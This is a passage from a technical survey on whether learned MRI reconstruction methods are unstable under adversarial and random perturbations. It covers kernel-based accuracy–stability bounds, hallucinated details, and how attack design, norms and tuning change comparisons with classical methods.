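Later authors have interpreted this evidence in different ways. The 2024 review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than sparsity-based methods. It also cites a finding that simple variational networks, the family that includes VarNet, are as sensitive as U-Nets, so repeatedly fitting the image to the measured data does not seem to protect much against these perturbations.

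In 2026, Buğday and colleagues made networks draw false lines in MRI scans, and they write that their results contradict those of Genzel and colleagues. They think most existing work supports the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but acknowledge there is no consensus. They cite theoretical results on the continuity of classical methods as a reason to expect stability, although a continuous method can still have a very large Lipschitz constant.

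The experiment by Buğday and colleagues conflicts with the claim that standard networks are resilient. However, it attacked only a U-Net and VarNet, so it provides much less evidence about how such networks compare with classical methods. A classical method might have failed as badly under an attack designed for it.

*A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) concentrates on methods that keep the classical objective but learn its penalty term from images instead of using total variation. When the forward operator changes, these methods need a few settings adjusted but no retraining. The benchmark excludes networks that clean up a crude reconstruction and networks that unroll a solver, because their training is tied to a particular task. The U-Net and VarNet belong to these groups, so the results cannot show whether Genzel and colleagues or their critics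 are right.

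## The view that missing measurements cause the instability

Genzel's and Darestani's groups found that classical methods can fail much as networks do when someone searches for a perturbation that harms them. A third view is that missing measurements cause both kinds of failure. If two different images give nearly the same measurements, a method that reconstructs both accurately has to turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in its output. In that case, developers can trade some accuracy for stability, but no method, learned or not, can be fully accurate and fully stable.

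Gottschling and colleagues worked out the mathematics in a paper whose claims became more general over time. Lecture slides by Antun and Colbrook (2021) list it with the subtitle "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable". By the time the paper appeared in *SIAM Review* in 2025, Gottschling and colleagues had dropped that subtitle and stated most of their results for any reconstruction method.

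### Two images with almost the same measurements

Suppose a reconstruction map R recovers two images, x and x′, each with an error below η, and their measurements differ by at most η:

‖R(Ax) − x‖ < η, ‖R(Ax′) − x′‖ < η, ‖Ax − Ax′‖ ≤ η

We can travel from x to x′ by way of the two reconstructions. The direct distance can't be longer than this detour, so

‖x − x′‖ < η + ‖R(Ax) − R(Ax′)‖ + η

The reconstructions are therefore more than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, although their measurements differ by at most η. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant:

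L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

This is the core bound of Gottschling and colleagues. The proof uses only R's errors on two images, so it applies to TV minimisation as well as networks. It also applies to a method that recovers x but returns a third image x″ for x′, with x″ replacing x′ in the bound. A method that does well on one image and badly on another with nearly the same measurements is therefore unstable too.

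A simple example of the bound is a scanner that takes one measurement of a two-pixel image. Let A = [1, 0.01], so that the scanner records the first pixel at full strength and the second at a hundredth of that. The image x = (0.5, 0) gives a reading of 0.5, and x′ = (0.5, 1) gives 0.51. With η = 0.01, the bound is (1 − 0.02)/0.01 = 98. To recover both images exactly, a method has to multiply the difference between the readings by 100, so noise of 0.01 in the reading of x is enough to turn its second pixel from dark to fully bright.

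A method can be more stable if it accepts some error. For a given error on both images, the table shows the smallest possible Lipschitz constant and the least error that then remains in x when noise adds 0.01 to its reading.

| Error on x and x′ without noise | Smallest Lipschitz constant | Error on x with noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.6 |
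| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The method in the last row returns (0.5, 0.5) for every reading. It is perfectly stable and handles noise better than the others, but its grey pixel matches neither image.

If the second entry of A is instead zero, both images give a reading of 0.5. A map returns only one image for that reading, so no map can recover both, however unstable it is. The returned image's distances from x and x′ add up to at least 1, so the worst-case error is at least 0.5, which the grey compromise achieves. A network trained only on x may return x perfectly and be wrong by 1 on x′, so a low training error can rule out the smallest possible worst-case error. Gottschling and colleagues contrast this with classification, where the training examples are samples of the function the network should learn. Here the examples (0.5, x) and (0.5, x′) give two answers for one input, so they are not samples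 of any function.

In the first version of the example, the kernel consists of the multiples of (0.01, −1). The difference between the two images, (0, 1), lies close to the kernel but not in it, so the scanner measures that difference only very weakly. Problems with as many measurements as pixels, such as deblurring, can have the same difficulty even when only the zero image lies in the kernel. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, by Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, analyses the trade-off between accuracy and stability for networks in cases that are not underdetermined.

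Trained networks show a similar trade-off. Adapting an experiment by Genzel and colleagues, Gottschling and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on 25,000 images of ellipses, using about 17 per cent of the Fourier coefficients. One had no noise in its measurements during the main stage of training, one finished training with slight noise, and one had noise up to a hundred times stronger. They used PGD to find damaging perturbations for ten images. The network trained without noise was the most accurate on clean data and the least stable, while the one trained with strong noise was the least accurate and the most stable. It also failed to reproduce the word "SIAM", added to a test image, which the other two recovered well.

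These results fit the theory but don't test it directly, because the experiment didn't establish whether the ellipse images include pairs with nearly equal measurements. Strong noise could have made the network ignore faint detail even without such pairs.

### How one image's details appear in another

A perfectly stable method can still invent things. Let d be a detail, such as a small lesion, that hardly affects the measurements, so that ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ. Suppose a method with Lipschitz constant L recovers the image x + d with an error of at most δ. We now scan x, which doesn't have the detail, with noise e no larger than δ. The measurements Ax + e differ from those of x + d by at most 2δ, so the two reconstructions differ by at most 2Lδ. Adding the method's own error gives

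‖R(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

With L = 2 and δ = 0.01, the reconstruction of x lies within 0.05 of x + d. If the detail d has size 1, it appears at almost full strength in the reconstruction of x, where it doesn't belong. With L = 100, the bound is 2.01, which is larger than the detail itself, so the method may reconstruct x correctly. A method that recovers x + d can avoid adding d to the reconstruction of x only if its output changes greatly in response to the small change that d makes in the measurements. Its output will then also change greatly in response to noise that resembles that small change.

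Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a U-Net that reconstructed brain scans from a fifth of the Fourier coefficients. They added a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure to one training image and trained the network on it and 1,200 other scans. They had designed the Mickey Mouse figure to lie in the kernel, whereas the thumb clearly affected the measurements. When they gave the network the same brain without either detail, the reconstruction contained Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. In a CT version with 50 views, they added the word "SIAM" to one of 95 training scans, and it reappeared in the reconstruction of the same scan without the word.

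Both experiments show the mechanism clearly, but they can't show how often it occurs. The group created details that barely changed the scanner's measurements, put them into the training data, and left out the same images without those details.

Their theorems about learned methods have similar limits. One is that a hallucinating network always exists, but the network in the proof ignores its input and always returns x + d, which no developer would accept. Another is that any method with a small error on its training images will hallucinate with high probability on infinitely many larger sets of images. The proof builds these sets by adding nearly invisible details to a training image, and the method hallucinates by leaving them out. Good results on the training data therefore don't rule out such failures, but the theorem doesn't show that real brain scans form one of these sets.

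### When a kernel does no harm

A large kernel causes instability only when the difference between two realistic images lies in or near it. Gottschling and colleagues note that an MRI scan with 256 by 256 pixels and a quarter of the measurements has a kernel of 49,152 dimensions, and that this leaves many ways for their conditions to arise.

Suppose a scanner measures three pixels with two readings, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃. The kernel consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −1). If we know that at most one pixel is bright, the difference between any two different possible images has at most two non-zero values, so it can't lie in the kernel. The readings for two such images always differ by at least about 0.62 times the distance between the images. Exact recovery therefore stretches differences between readings by a factor of at most about 1.62, even though a third of the information is missing.

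Compressed sensing theory generalises this example. It assumes that the images are close to sparse, for instance in wavelets, and that A satisfies the robust null space property, which roughly means that A can't map a sparse image to almost zero unless the image is itself almost zero. Sparse regularisation then has a guarantee like the one for TV minimisation, with an error limited by the noise and by the image's distance from a sparse one. Two sparse images with almost equal measurements must be almost equal, because the reconstruction has to be close to both. The conditions for the core bound therefore can't hold in a way that implies harmful instability.

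Gottschling and colleagues conclude that classical methods are generally less susceptible to the failures they describe. This conclusion depends partly on how they define a hallucination. They don't count an error as one if the image is not close to sparse, because nobody had reason to expect a good reconstruction, but a radiologist would still be looking at a wrong image. They also argue that the errors of wavelet methods tend to look like wavelets, which are easier to recognise as artefacts than a false structure that resembles anatomy.

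The choice of measurements can determine whether these conditions hold. Genzel, Macdonald and März varied the sampling mask, the pattern that determines which Fourier coefficients the scanner records. When they sampled along vertical lines, both TV minimisation and a network became more fragile. A missing vertical line removes every wave pattern with a particular number of cycles across the image, however the pattern varies from top to bottom. Details made up largely of those patterns then hardly affect the measurements.

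This experiment supports the third view better than the attacks on individual networks do, because it changed the measurements and the two very different methods deteriorated together. It doesn't show that the measurements account for all of a network's instability, because the core bound gives only the minimum instability that a given accuracy requires, and training may produce a network with far more.

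### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

Where an accurate and stable map exists, a large enough network can approximate it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved that it may still be impossible to compute such a network. For any whole number K above 2 and any limit M on the number of training examples, they constructed well-conditioned problems with three properties:

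- No algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 1 digits, but any such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 2 digits from at most M training examples.

An invented example shows how a solution can exist and yet be out of reach. Suppose we want to

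minimise |z₁| + |z₂| subject to z₁ + a·z₂ = 1

If a is slightly below 1, the solution is (1, 0). If a is slightly above 1, the solution is (0, 1/a), which is about 1.41 away. A computer works with approximations of a. It can read more digits, but it must eventually stop and answer. If a is exactly 1, the approximation it has when it stops also fits values slightly below and slightly above 1. It would give the same answer for all of these values, so its error would be about 0.7 or more for some of them. Yet for each value of a there is a correct solution, and a trivial network that returns it.

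Unlike a troublesome pair of images, this obstacle concerns finding the network, and it can arise even when the reconstruction problem itself is well behaved. The result is about the worst problems in a family constructed for the proof, so it doesn't imply that training must fail for the Fourier measurements of an ordinary MRI scanner.

Colbrook and colleagues also gave conditions under which an algorithm can succeed. Their fast iterative restarted networks, or FIRENETs, unroll a classical optimisation algorithm for sparse recovery and restart it at intervals to speed up convergence. If the image is nearly sparse in wavelets and the measurements satisfy a version of the null space property, the error is at most a constant times the noise and the distance from sparsity, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. A FIRENET therefore needs a number of layers proportional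 to log(1/ε) to reach a precision of ε.

The group proved this stability and also checked it numerically. FIRENETs show that networks need not be unstable, but their guarantee holds only under the same assumptions as sparse regularisation, and it doesn't cover the higher accuracy that makes trained networks attractive.

### Measuring how ambiguous a problem is

Iagaru and colleagues consider only realistic images, rather than asking whether A has a kernel. Their worst-case kernel size is the largest distance between two realistic images that could have produced the same measurements with noise of at most ε. In the two-pixel example with A = [1, 0.01], if x and x′ are the only realistic images, the worst-case kernel size is 1 with noise of up to 0.01.

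Every method has a worst-case error of at least half this size, which is why no error in the last column of the table fell below 0.5. The worst-case error is at most the full size if a method returns only realistic images that are consistent, meaning that they reproduce the measurements to within the noise. The grey compromise achieves an error of 0.5 but is not a realistic image. A method that has to return x or x′ will be wrong by 1 when the other is true.

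Consistency also limits which false details a method can add. If x is the true image and a consistent method returns x + d, the measurements of both images lie within ε of the recorded data. The two sets of measurements therefore differ by at most 2ε, so the method can add only false details that barely change the measurements.

The group then proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a consistent method with realistic outputs to add a false detail d to scans of x. This happens exactly when the method is too accurate on scans of x + d, meaning that its error is at most half the size of d over the relevant noise vectors and zero for at least one of them. The same data can come from x with one noise vector or from x + d with another, and the method gives the same answer in both cases. A tester can check the condition on a known image x + d, provided that x is also realistic, without knowing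 the true image behind a patient's scan.

Iagaru and colleagues conclude from a related theorem that training with random noise doesn't protect against hallucinations, because a method that is too stable will produce them. Gottschling and colleagues had written that learning stable maps can reduce both instability and hallucination. The two-pixel example suggests how both can be right. Noise may push a network towards the grey compromise, which is stable and adds no false bright or dark pixel, but loses the detail. A network that is stable and still returns realistic images has to give the same answer for x and x′, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

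To estimate the worst-case kernel size, the group searches a dataset for images that fit the same measurements and takes the largest distance between them. Adding more images can only raise the estimate towards the true value. A large estimate is therefore a warning that applies to any method, but a small one does not prove that a method is safe.

### Whether real images form such pairs

In the clearest test, Iagaru and colleagues reduced MNIST images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 144, which leaves a kernel of at least 640 dimensions. No two digits in the dataset had exactly the same small version, so the estimated kernel size without noise was zero. A network trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits without a hallucination, including 1s, 3s and 4s, which the group had kept out of the training set. But the closest small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. When the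 group added noise of size 0.3 or 0.6, networks trained for those levels turned some digits into others, with more and worse errors at the larger level. The operator was the same throughout, so a kernel alone did not cause the hallucinations, which appeared once noise made some digits hard to tell apart.

For MRI, they searched more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices, simulating a single coil and an eightfold reduction in measurements, and found no usable pairs. Even for the slices with the closest measurements, a U-Net reconstructed the details that distinguished them, so the group could not treat the difference as noise.

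A likely reason is that people's brains differ in their broad shapes, which appear in the low frequencies that the scanner records in full. If 95 per cent of the squared difference between two slices lies in the recorded coefficients, their measurements differ by 97 per cent of the distance between the images, and exact recovery of both requires a Lipschitz constant of only about 1.03. Gottschling and colleagues had warned that a network becomes unstable if it learns to recover two training images with nearly equal measurements. If other MRI datasets are like this one, accuracy on whole training scans does not force networks to be very unstable, and their instability needs further explanation.

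Iagaru and colleagues had no natural pairs, so they made their own. They took a detail from one scan, kept only the part in the kernel, and blended it into another scan. In this way they added and removed blood vessels, replaced a ventricle (one of the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) and added a cyst of the pineal gland. They judged the new images realistic, yet the U-Net's reconstructions hardly changed and showed none of the pasted details. If one of the new images had been the patient's real anatomy, the network would have missed the difference. In one such case, reconstructions from ten further noisy versions of the measurements differed from the first by at most about 1 per cent of the missing anomaly's size, so the network was very stable even though it missed the anomaly every time.

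By contrast, much of a larger abnormality, labelled as a mass, was visible in the measurements, and the part in the kernel no longer looked like the original. A consistent method therefore could not have falsely added that mass in its original form. The group also made 2,000 pairs of images by swapping ventricles and kept 1,686 after removing unsuitable ones. The U-Net's worst-case errors were of the same order as the distance between the images in a pair. They rarely fell to the theoretical minimum of half that distance, and some exceeded the full distance, because two images are only a small sample of those that fit the data.

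The argument depends on whether the pasted images could be real. The group judged this by eye, but a pasted cyst that has lost its visible part may look plausible and still be anatomically impossible. A scanner with several coils would also record more information than the single coil they simulated.

Satellite images gave similarly mixed results. Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the ground with pixels 10 metres wide, and the group studied a diffusion model that generates several possible versions of each image, sharpened to 2.5 metres. Replacing intact buildings with damaged ones barely changed the coarse image, so no method could tell from that image alone whether the buildings were damaged. When the group tried to remove a cluster of houses in the same way, the houses only became blurred. A consistent method can therefore be trusted to show that something like houses is there.

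The dataset had only 179 pairs of sharp and coarse images, too few to find different sharp images that fitted the same coarse one. Iagaru and colleagues therefore cut the images into roughly 100,000 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels when sharp and 4 by 4 when coarse, so that the search could find such matches among the patches. Using patches is reasonable because each coarse pixel depends only on the sharp pixels close to it. But patches overstate the ambiguity if the surrounding image helps show which sharp patch is correct. For example, a grey strip seen alone could be a road or a roof, but the full image might show a road leading up to it on both sides.

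The failed search for MRI pairs is also weaker evidence than the number of slices suggests. The most important pair to a doctor is the same brain with and without a small lesion, and a dataset that contains each patient once can't include such a pair, however many patients it has. Scans of the same people before and after a lesion appeared would come closer, although the patient's position and other anatomy would also have changed between scans.

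## How the design of the test changes the verdict

Researchers have tested similar networks on similar scans and still disagreed about whether learned reconstruction is unstable. Much of the disagreement comes from how they designed their tests. They attacked different methods, added the perturbation in different places, measured damage differently, and gave the classical method different amounts of help.

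### Which methods are attacked

In 2019 Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable methods. A year later Genzel and colleagues, in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, found networks at least as robust as total variation (TV) minimisation. Both conclusions can fit the same pair of methods, as these invented reconstruction errors show:

| Perturbation made for | Network's error | Classical method's error |
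|---|---|---|
| Neither (clean data) | 4% | 7% |
| The network | 18% | 9% |
| The classical method | 6% | 20% |

An experimenter who attacks only the network sees the first two rows, where the network's error more than quadruples and the classical method's error hardly changes, so networks look unstable. An experimenter who attacks each method separately finds the network slightly more robust, with an error of 18 per cent against 20 per cent for the classical method. Subtracting the error on clean data reverses the order again, because the network's error has grown by 14 percentage points and the classical method's by 13.

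A test without the third row can't verify that the instabilities are exclusive to deep learning, which Antun and colleagues gave as the purpose of their comparison with a classical method. In the first version of their paper on the kernel, Gottschling and colleagues accurately described sparse regularisation as "much more stable to the given perturbations", but those perturbations had been made for networks.

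The opposite one-sided test, using only perturbations made for TV minimisation, would have favoured networks. Genzel and colleagues found that these perturbations did not transfer to their networks, so someone who ran only this test could have concluded that classical methods are unstable and networks are not.

Testing every perturbation on every method also helps to check the searches for worst-case perturbations. If a perturbation made for the network harms the classical method more than the perturbation made for the classical method does, the search against the classical method was too weak. The best available estimate of a method's worst-case error is therefore the highest error that any of the tested perturbations causes.

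### Where the perturbation is placed

Most of the attacks by Antun and colleagues changed the image and passed the change through the scanner's forward operator. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020) argued in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* that attackers should perturb the measurements instead. Their main example is a scanner that records one image component at full strength and another at a small fraction of that, say a hundredth. An exact reconstruction multiplies the second measurement by 100. If an attacker changes the second image component by 0.01, the measurement changes by 0.0001 and the reconstruction by 0.01, so the method looks stable. If the attacker adds 0.01 directly to the second measurement, the reconstruction changes by 1.

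Raj and colleagues also objected that some measurement errors don't correspond to any change in the image, so an attack on the image can never produce them. They added that the real scanner may differ slightly from the operator assumed in training, which can cause errors of the same kind.

How much these objections matter depends on the scanner. In single-coil MRI, the Fourier transform preserves length and each recorded coefficient can vary independently. If the image can take complex values, image changes of length up to η therefore produce exactly the set of measurement changes of length up to η. Attacking the image is then equivalent to attacking the measurements under an ℓ2 limit.

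Perturbing the image is not equivalent to perturbing the measurements when there are several coils. Antun and colleagues tested one network on 15 coils, each recording 15 per cent of the samples, which gives 2.25 measurements per pixel. Changes to the image can therefore span at most about 44 per cent of the dimensions of the measurement space. They probably cannot reproduce a fault in a single coil, because such a fault makes that coil's data inconsistent with the data from the other coils.

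How much the main example of Raj and colleagues matters in a given problem depends on the operator's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one. The condition number is 100 in the version above and 1 for single-coil MRI. In their own experiments, it was about 2 for random Gaussian measurements, and 8.9 and 7.9 for two sets of measurements based on the discrete cosine transform.

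In their 2019 preprint, Antun and colleagues had already given a reason for perturbing the image: such a change could come from a slight movement of the patient or from small anatomical differences between people. Noise and faulty equipment, by contrast, perturb the measurements. On this reading, perturbing the image and perturbing the measurements test different things. If the patient has changed by r, the correct reconstruction is x + r and a method that returns the original image x has missed the change, but if the change is noise, the correct reconstruction is still x.

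Patient movement is not a very good example of a tiny perturbation. If the edge of a bone separates a brightness of 0.2 from one of 0.8, a shift of one pixel changes the pixels along that edge by 0.6. If the patient moves during the scan, the measurements also come from several positions, so the error is easier to model in the measurements than in the image. Darestani and colleagues list motion among the measurement errors, together with coil failure and drift of the main magnet.

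### How damage is measured

An ℓ2 error of a given size can be a faint haze over the whole image or one bright dot. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, argued that a local false detail is more likely to cause a misdiagnosis than a slight loss of quality everywhere. They took the code of Genzel and colleagues and changed the attacker's objective to

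maximise ‖φ ⊙ (R(y + e) − R(y))‖₂ subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

Here e is the perturbation of the measurements, and the mask φ is 1 inside a disc of radius five pixels and 0 elsewhere, so only damage inside the disc counts. They ran the search with the disc in 64 different positions and kept the perturbation that caused the largest change in any single pixel of the reconstruction (the ℓ∞ norm of the damage).

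The attack on TV minimisation produced bright spikes, often far above the normal range of brightness. To see how much of a spike was already present in the data, Alaifari and colleagues converted each perturbation e into an image r, the only image that would produce e and has no component in the kernel of A. They divided the largest change in the reconstruction by the largest value in r. The table shows this amplification factor, averaged over 50 artificial images of ellipses. Tira and TiraFL are networks of the kind that Genzel and colleagues had tested, trained with random noise in the measurements. The scanner samples along lines through the centre of the Fourier plane, and 25, 40 and 80 lines cover 11, 17 and 32 per cent of the coefficients.

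| Perturbation, relative to measurements | TV, 25 lines | TV, 40 lines | TV, 80 lines | Tira, 40 lines | TiraFL, 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.12 | 6.23 | 3.15 | 7.29 | 7.36 |
| 1% | 9.05 | 5.64 | 3.55 | 5.91 | 5.67 |
| 2% | 9.05 | 5.88 | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.59 |
| 4% | 9.06 | 6.88 | 3.19 | 2.38 | 2.34 |
| 10% | 8.80 | 5.65 | 2.99 | 1.80 | 1.77 |

Above 1 per cent, the networks amplified the spikes much less than TV minimisation did. At 0.5 and 1 per cent they did no better, and the results varied widely between images (Tira's factor of 7.29 has a standard deviation of 5.00). A perturbation made for Tira produced a worse artefact in the TV image than in Tira's own. A perturbation made for TV minimisation left no visible artefact in the networks' images.

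For TV minimisation, the factor stays close to the number of pixels divided by the number of measurements, which is 9.4, 6.0 and 3.1 for the three sampling patterns. Alaifari and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-dimensional argument. Let δ be a spike of height 1 in a single pixel, and suppose that a method recovers both x and x + δ exactly. An attacker who adds Aδ to the measurements of x gets the measurements of x + δ, so the method returns the spike at full height. The image r that corresponds to Aδ contains only the recorded part of the spike. With 17 per cent of the coefficients recorded, the peak of r is at most 0.17, so the method amplifies it at least sixfold. In the ℓ2 norm, r has length 0.41 and the amplification is only about 2.4.

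The spikes therefore follow from the accuracy that compressed sensing theory guarantees. With suitable random sampling, the required number of measurements grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels, so the amplification can become arbitrarily large as the resolution increases.

This also limits what the networks' better results show. A network that leaves out the spike when given the measurements of x + δ would also leave out a real bright dot in the same place. Alaifari and colleagues note that training with noise affects how well these networks recover detail, and expect a different factor for networks trained with less noise.

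They call the spikes "toy artifacts" and accept that a practitioner could disregard a single bright pixel. Their argument also covers wider features, but with a weaker guarantee. For a flat bump k pixels wide, the minimum growth factor is divided by k, so with a sampling factor of 6, a six-pixel bump need not grow at all. The perturbation r also contains a noticeable spike itself, except at very low noise levels.

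The choice of measure changes how the same methods rank. Genzel and colleagues found networks and TV minimisation similarly robust in the ℓ2 norm, but in the ℓ∞ norm TV minimisation does worse once the perturbation exceeds 1 per cent. The networks' errors may be more serious when judged by eye. Alaifari and colleagues say an invented feature is arguably worse than the overall loss of quality in TV images, though they add that networks produce severe invented features only at relatively high noise levels.

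### How strong the search is

A successful attack proves that a method can fail under a perturbation of that size, but an attack may fail only because its search was poor. Research on classifiers has repeatedly shown this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) circumvented defences that had seemed to work because they deprived the attacker of useful gradients. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 in response to such unreliable tests. It runs four attacks that need no manual tuning, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

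Classical reconstruction methods can mask gradients unintentionally. Many solvers include a shrinkage step, which moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. Suppose this amount is 0.5, a coefficient is zero in the clean data, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. Shrinkage removes any slight change, so the slope at the starting point is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) does not change the coefficient. Yet a change of 2 would add a false detail of size 1.5 to the image. A search starting at 0.8 would find a slope of 1 and increase the change to the limit of 2.

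Random starting points are especially useful against classical methods. Genzel and colleagues ran each search several times from random starts and kept the worst result. But to make the gradients computable, they had to run fewer iterations of the total-variation (TV) solver, and they started it from precomputed values to compensate. Their attack on TV minimisation may therefore still have been weaker than their attacks on networks.

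Several simple checks can expose a weak search. More steps or a larger budget should not reduce the damage, and random noise of the same size should not do more damage than the perturbation the search found. If the error is still rising at the last step, the search stopped too early. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the search found the worst case.

Testing remained uneven in 2025 and 2026. The benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* left out a stronger combination of segmentation attacks that had been available since 2023, and Buğday and colleagues used a single type of search on their MRI networks. One successful search is enough to show fragility, but a failure would have been weak evidence of stability. The main comparisons of networks with classical reconstruction also used only one type of gradient search against each method, far less variety than AutoAttack provides.

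Better attacks alone cannot prove which of two methods is more stable, because a proof also needs an upper limit on the more stable method's worst-case error. If theory guaranteed that a classical method's error never exceeded 30 per cent at a given perturbation budget, and an attack with the same budget raised a network's error to 35 per cent, the network would be less stable at that budget. Theory rarely provides a usable limit for classical methods on real scans.

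### How the classical method is tuned

Genzel and colleagues tuned the smoothing weight of TV minimisation separately for each noise level, while a single trained network had to handle every level. In their tests on ellipses, they even chose the weight using the test images. TV minimisation would not have this advantage in a hospital, where nobody knows in advance how large a disturbance will be. The networks' good results are therefore more convincing than they would be against a poorly tuned method.

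Auras and colleagues note that many classical stability guarantees depend on choosing the regularisation according to the noise level. A test that fixes the regularisation weight on clean data and then adds strong noise therefore doesn't evaluate the method those guarantees describe.

Antun and colleagues did not tune their classical method in this way. The version in their 2019 preprint looks for an image that fits the measurements exactly, as if they contained no noise. It still withstood the perturbations made for networks, so careful tuning cannot explain its stability against them.

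The verdict also depends on whether the experimenter tunes the method for random noise or for the worst case. In the earlier example of a scanner that records 99 image components at full strength and one at a tenth, suppose that the weak component has size 1 in the true image. The method multiplies its measurement by a factor g, which would be 10 for exact recovery. If random noise of length 0.2 is spread evenly over the 100 measurements, only about 0.02 falls on the weak one, and the best g is 9.6. With that setting, an attacker who puts the whole 0.2 there can raise the error in that component to 1.96. A method tuned for this attack would set g to zero, which limits the error to 1 but loses the detail completely. Neither setting is fair in general, so a comparison needs to include both.

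### A comparison that could settle the dispute

*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) notes that comparisons between methods depend on the problem and the measure, and calls for new and more diverse benchmarks. To settle the dispute over stability, a benchmark would have to compare families of methods instead of one version of each, because developers can tune either kind of method to give up detail for stability. For each family, experimenters could plot the error on clean scans against the worst-case error under attack for a range of settings. A family would be clearly better only if it had the lower worst-case error at every level of error on clean scans.

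The methods tested should include a network that cleans up a crude reconstruction, an unrolled network, TV minimisation and wavelet-based reconstruction. All of them should work from the same raw data from several coils. Genzel and colleagues instead simulated a single coil from finished knee images, partly because TV minimisation would otherwise have been a weak competitor. Experimenters should attack each method with several types of search from many starting points, then test every perturbation they find on every method.

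Perturbation budgets should start at the scanner's measured noise level and rise from there, with perturbations added directly to the measurements. A separate test could change the image and judge each method against the changed image. The range of budgets matters because a benchmark that reported only one could make the networks look either stable or unstable. Genzel and colleagues raised the budget until TV minimisation no longer gave an acceptable picture. In their tests on ellipses, the networks' errors were almost imperceptible up to 3 per cent noise for Fourier measurements and 1 per cent for CT, but false ellipses appeared at the highest levels.

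No single norm measures every kind of damage that matters. The ℓ2 error would measure overall quality, and the largest error within any small disc would detect local artefacts without giving too much weight to a single pixel. Radiologists who didn't know which method produced each image could then mark false or missing lesions.

The scans should be a random sample, with enough confirmed lesions to test whether stable methods erase them. Darestani and colleagues attacked 10 knee images, Genzel and colleagues averaged their knee results over 30, and Alaifari and colleagues used 50 artificial images. If a method produces no false lesions in 10 scans, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With none in 1,000 scans, the limit falls to 0.3 per cent. A set of artificial images that exactly fit the classical assumptions would also show whether a classical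 method did badly because it was unstable or because the scans didn't suit it.

Experimenters could test whether missing measurements cause the instability by repeating the comparison at several sampling rates and retraining the networks each time. If networks and classical methods became more stable together as the scanner recorded more, that would support this explanation. If the networks stayed fragile while equally accurate classical methods became stable, the cause would have to lie in the networks or their training.

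## Whether such failures occur without an adversary

Nobody tampers with the data in an ordinary MRI scan. Searching for the worst perturbation of a limited size shows how much damage is possible, but a hospital also needs to know how often such damage occurs without an adversary. Noise, the patient's position or an unfamiliar type of scan could cause it.

### Noise drawn at random

In the 2020 version of their paper on the kernel, Gottschling and colleagues argued that damaging perturbations "are not rare events". They tested this on Deep MRI, one of the networks Antun's group had found to be fragile. They drew 100 vectors of Gaussian noise, added each one to the same image, simulated the scan and reconstructed the image. Judging by eye, they kept the vector that produced the largest artefact. They repeated this with 20 new vectors and finally with a single one. The network introduced a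 false dark area into the image. Adding noise to the image reasonably imitates a scanner here, because with a single coil it is equivalent to adding the same kind of noise to the measurements.

Keeping the worst of 100 noise draws is a very weak search. Suppose a scan has 10,000 measured values, each with noise of typical size σ, and the reconstruction is sensitive to one particular direction. An ordinary draw has a component of about σ in that direction, and the largest component among 100 draws is about 2.7σ. An attacker could put the same total amount of noise entirely in that direction, for a component of 100σ. The selected noise is therefore much closer to ordinary noise than to an adversarial perturbation, and any artefact it causes should appear more faintly in many other draws.

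The single draw is the most informative because nobody selected it. Its failure implies, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at least 5 per cent, compared with at least 0.05 per cent for one or more failures in 100 draws. But either figure would apply only to that image, network and noise level, and the group already knew the network was fragile. Their theorems on random noise show only that the probability of failure is above zero.

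Genzel, Macdonald and März got a more reassuring result with a much larger set of networks. They had trained the networks with random noise, and the networks withstood it well. The training probably matters, since the CT network that Huang's group tested was also less affected by noise after retraining on noisy data. Random noise is probably the easiest disturbance to prepare for, because a developer can measure its strength in a real scanner and train with it.

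### A patient lying at a different angle

Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, searched for damaging changes that could plausibly occur in practice. They attacked VarNet and a simpler U-Net on multi-coil scans, targeting regions that matter for diagnosis. One attack added noise to the measurements and the other rotated the image. Both networks were sensitive enough that a scan could lose relevant diagnostic information. The group was surprised that VarNet was about as sensitive as the U-Net, since it is more sophisticated.

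The rotations were still chosen to do harm, but they are more relevant to ordinary use than the noise is. A noise attack depends on a very large number of values being set in just the right way, which will practically never happen by chance. A rotation within the image plane has only one value, the angle, and patients lie at slightly different angles anyway. If their positions were spread evenly over a range of ten degrees, and the harmful angles covered half a degree, one patient in twenty would lie at a harmful angle without any attacker. For a hospital, the share of angles that cause harm is therefore more useful to know than the damage at the worst angle.

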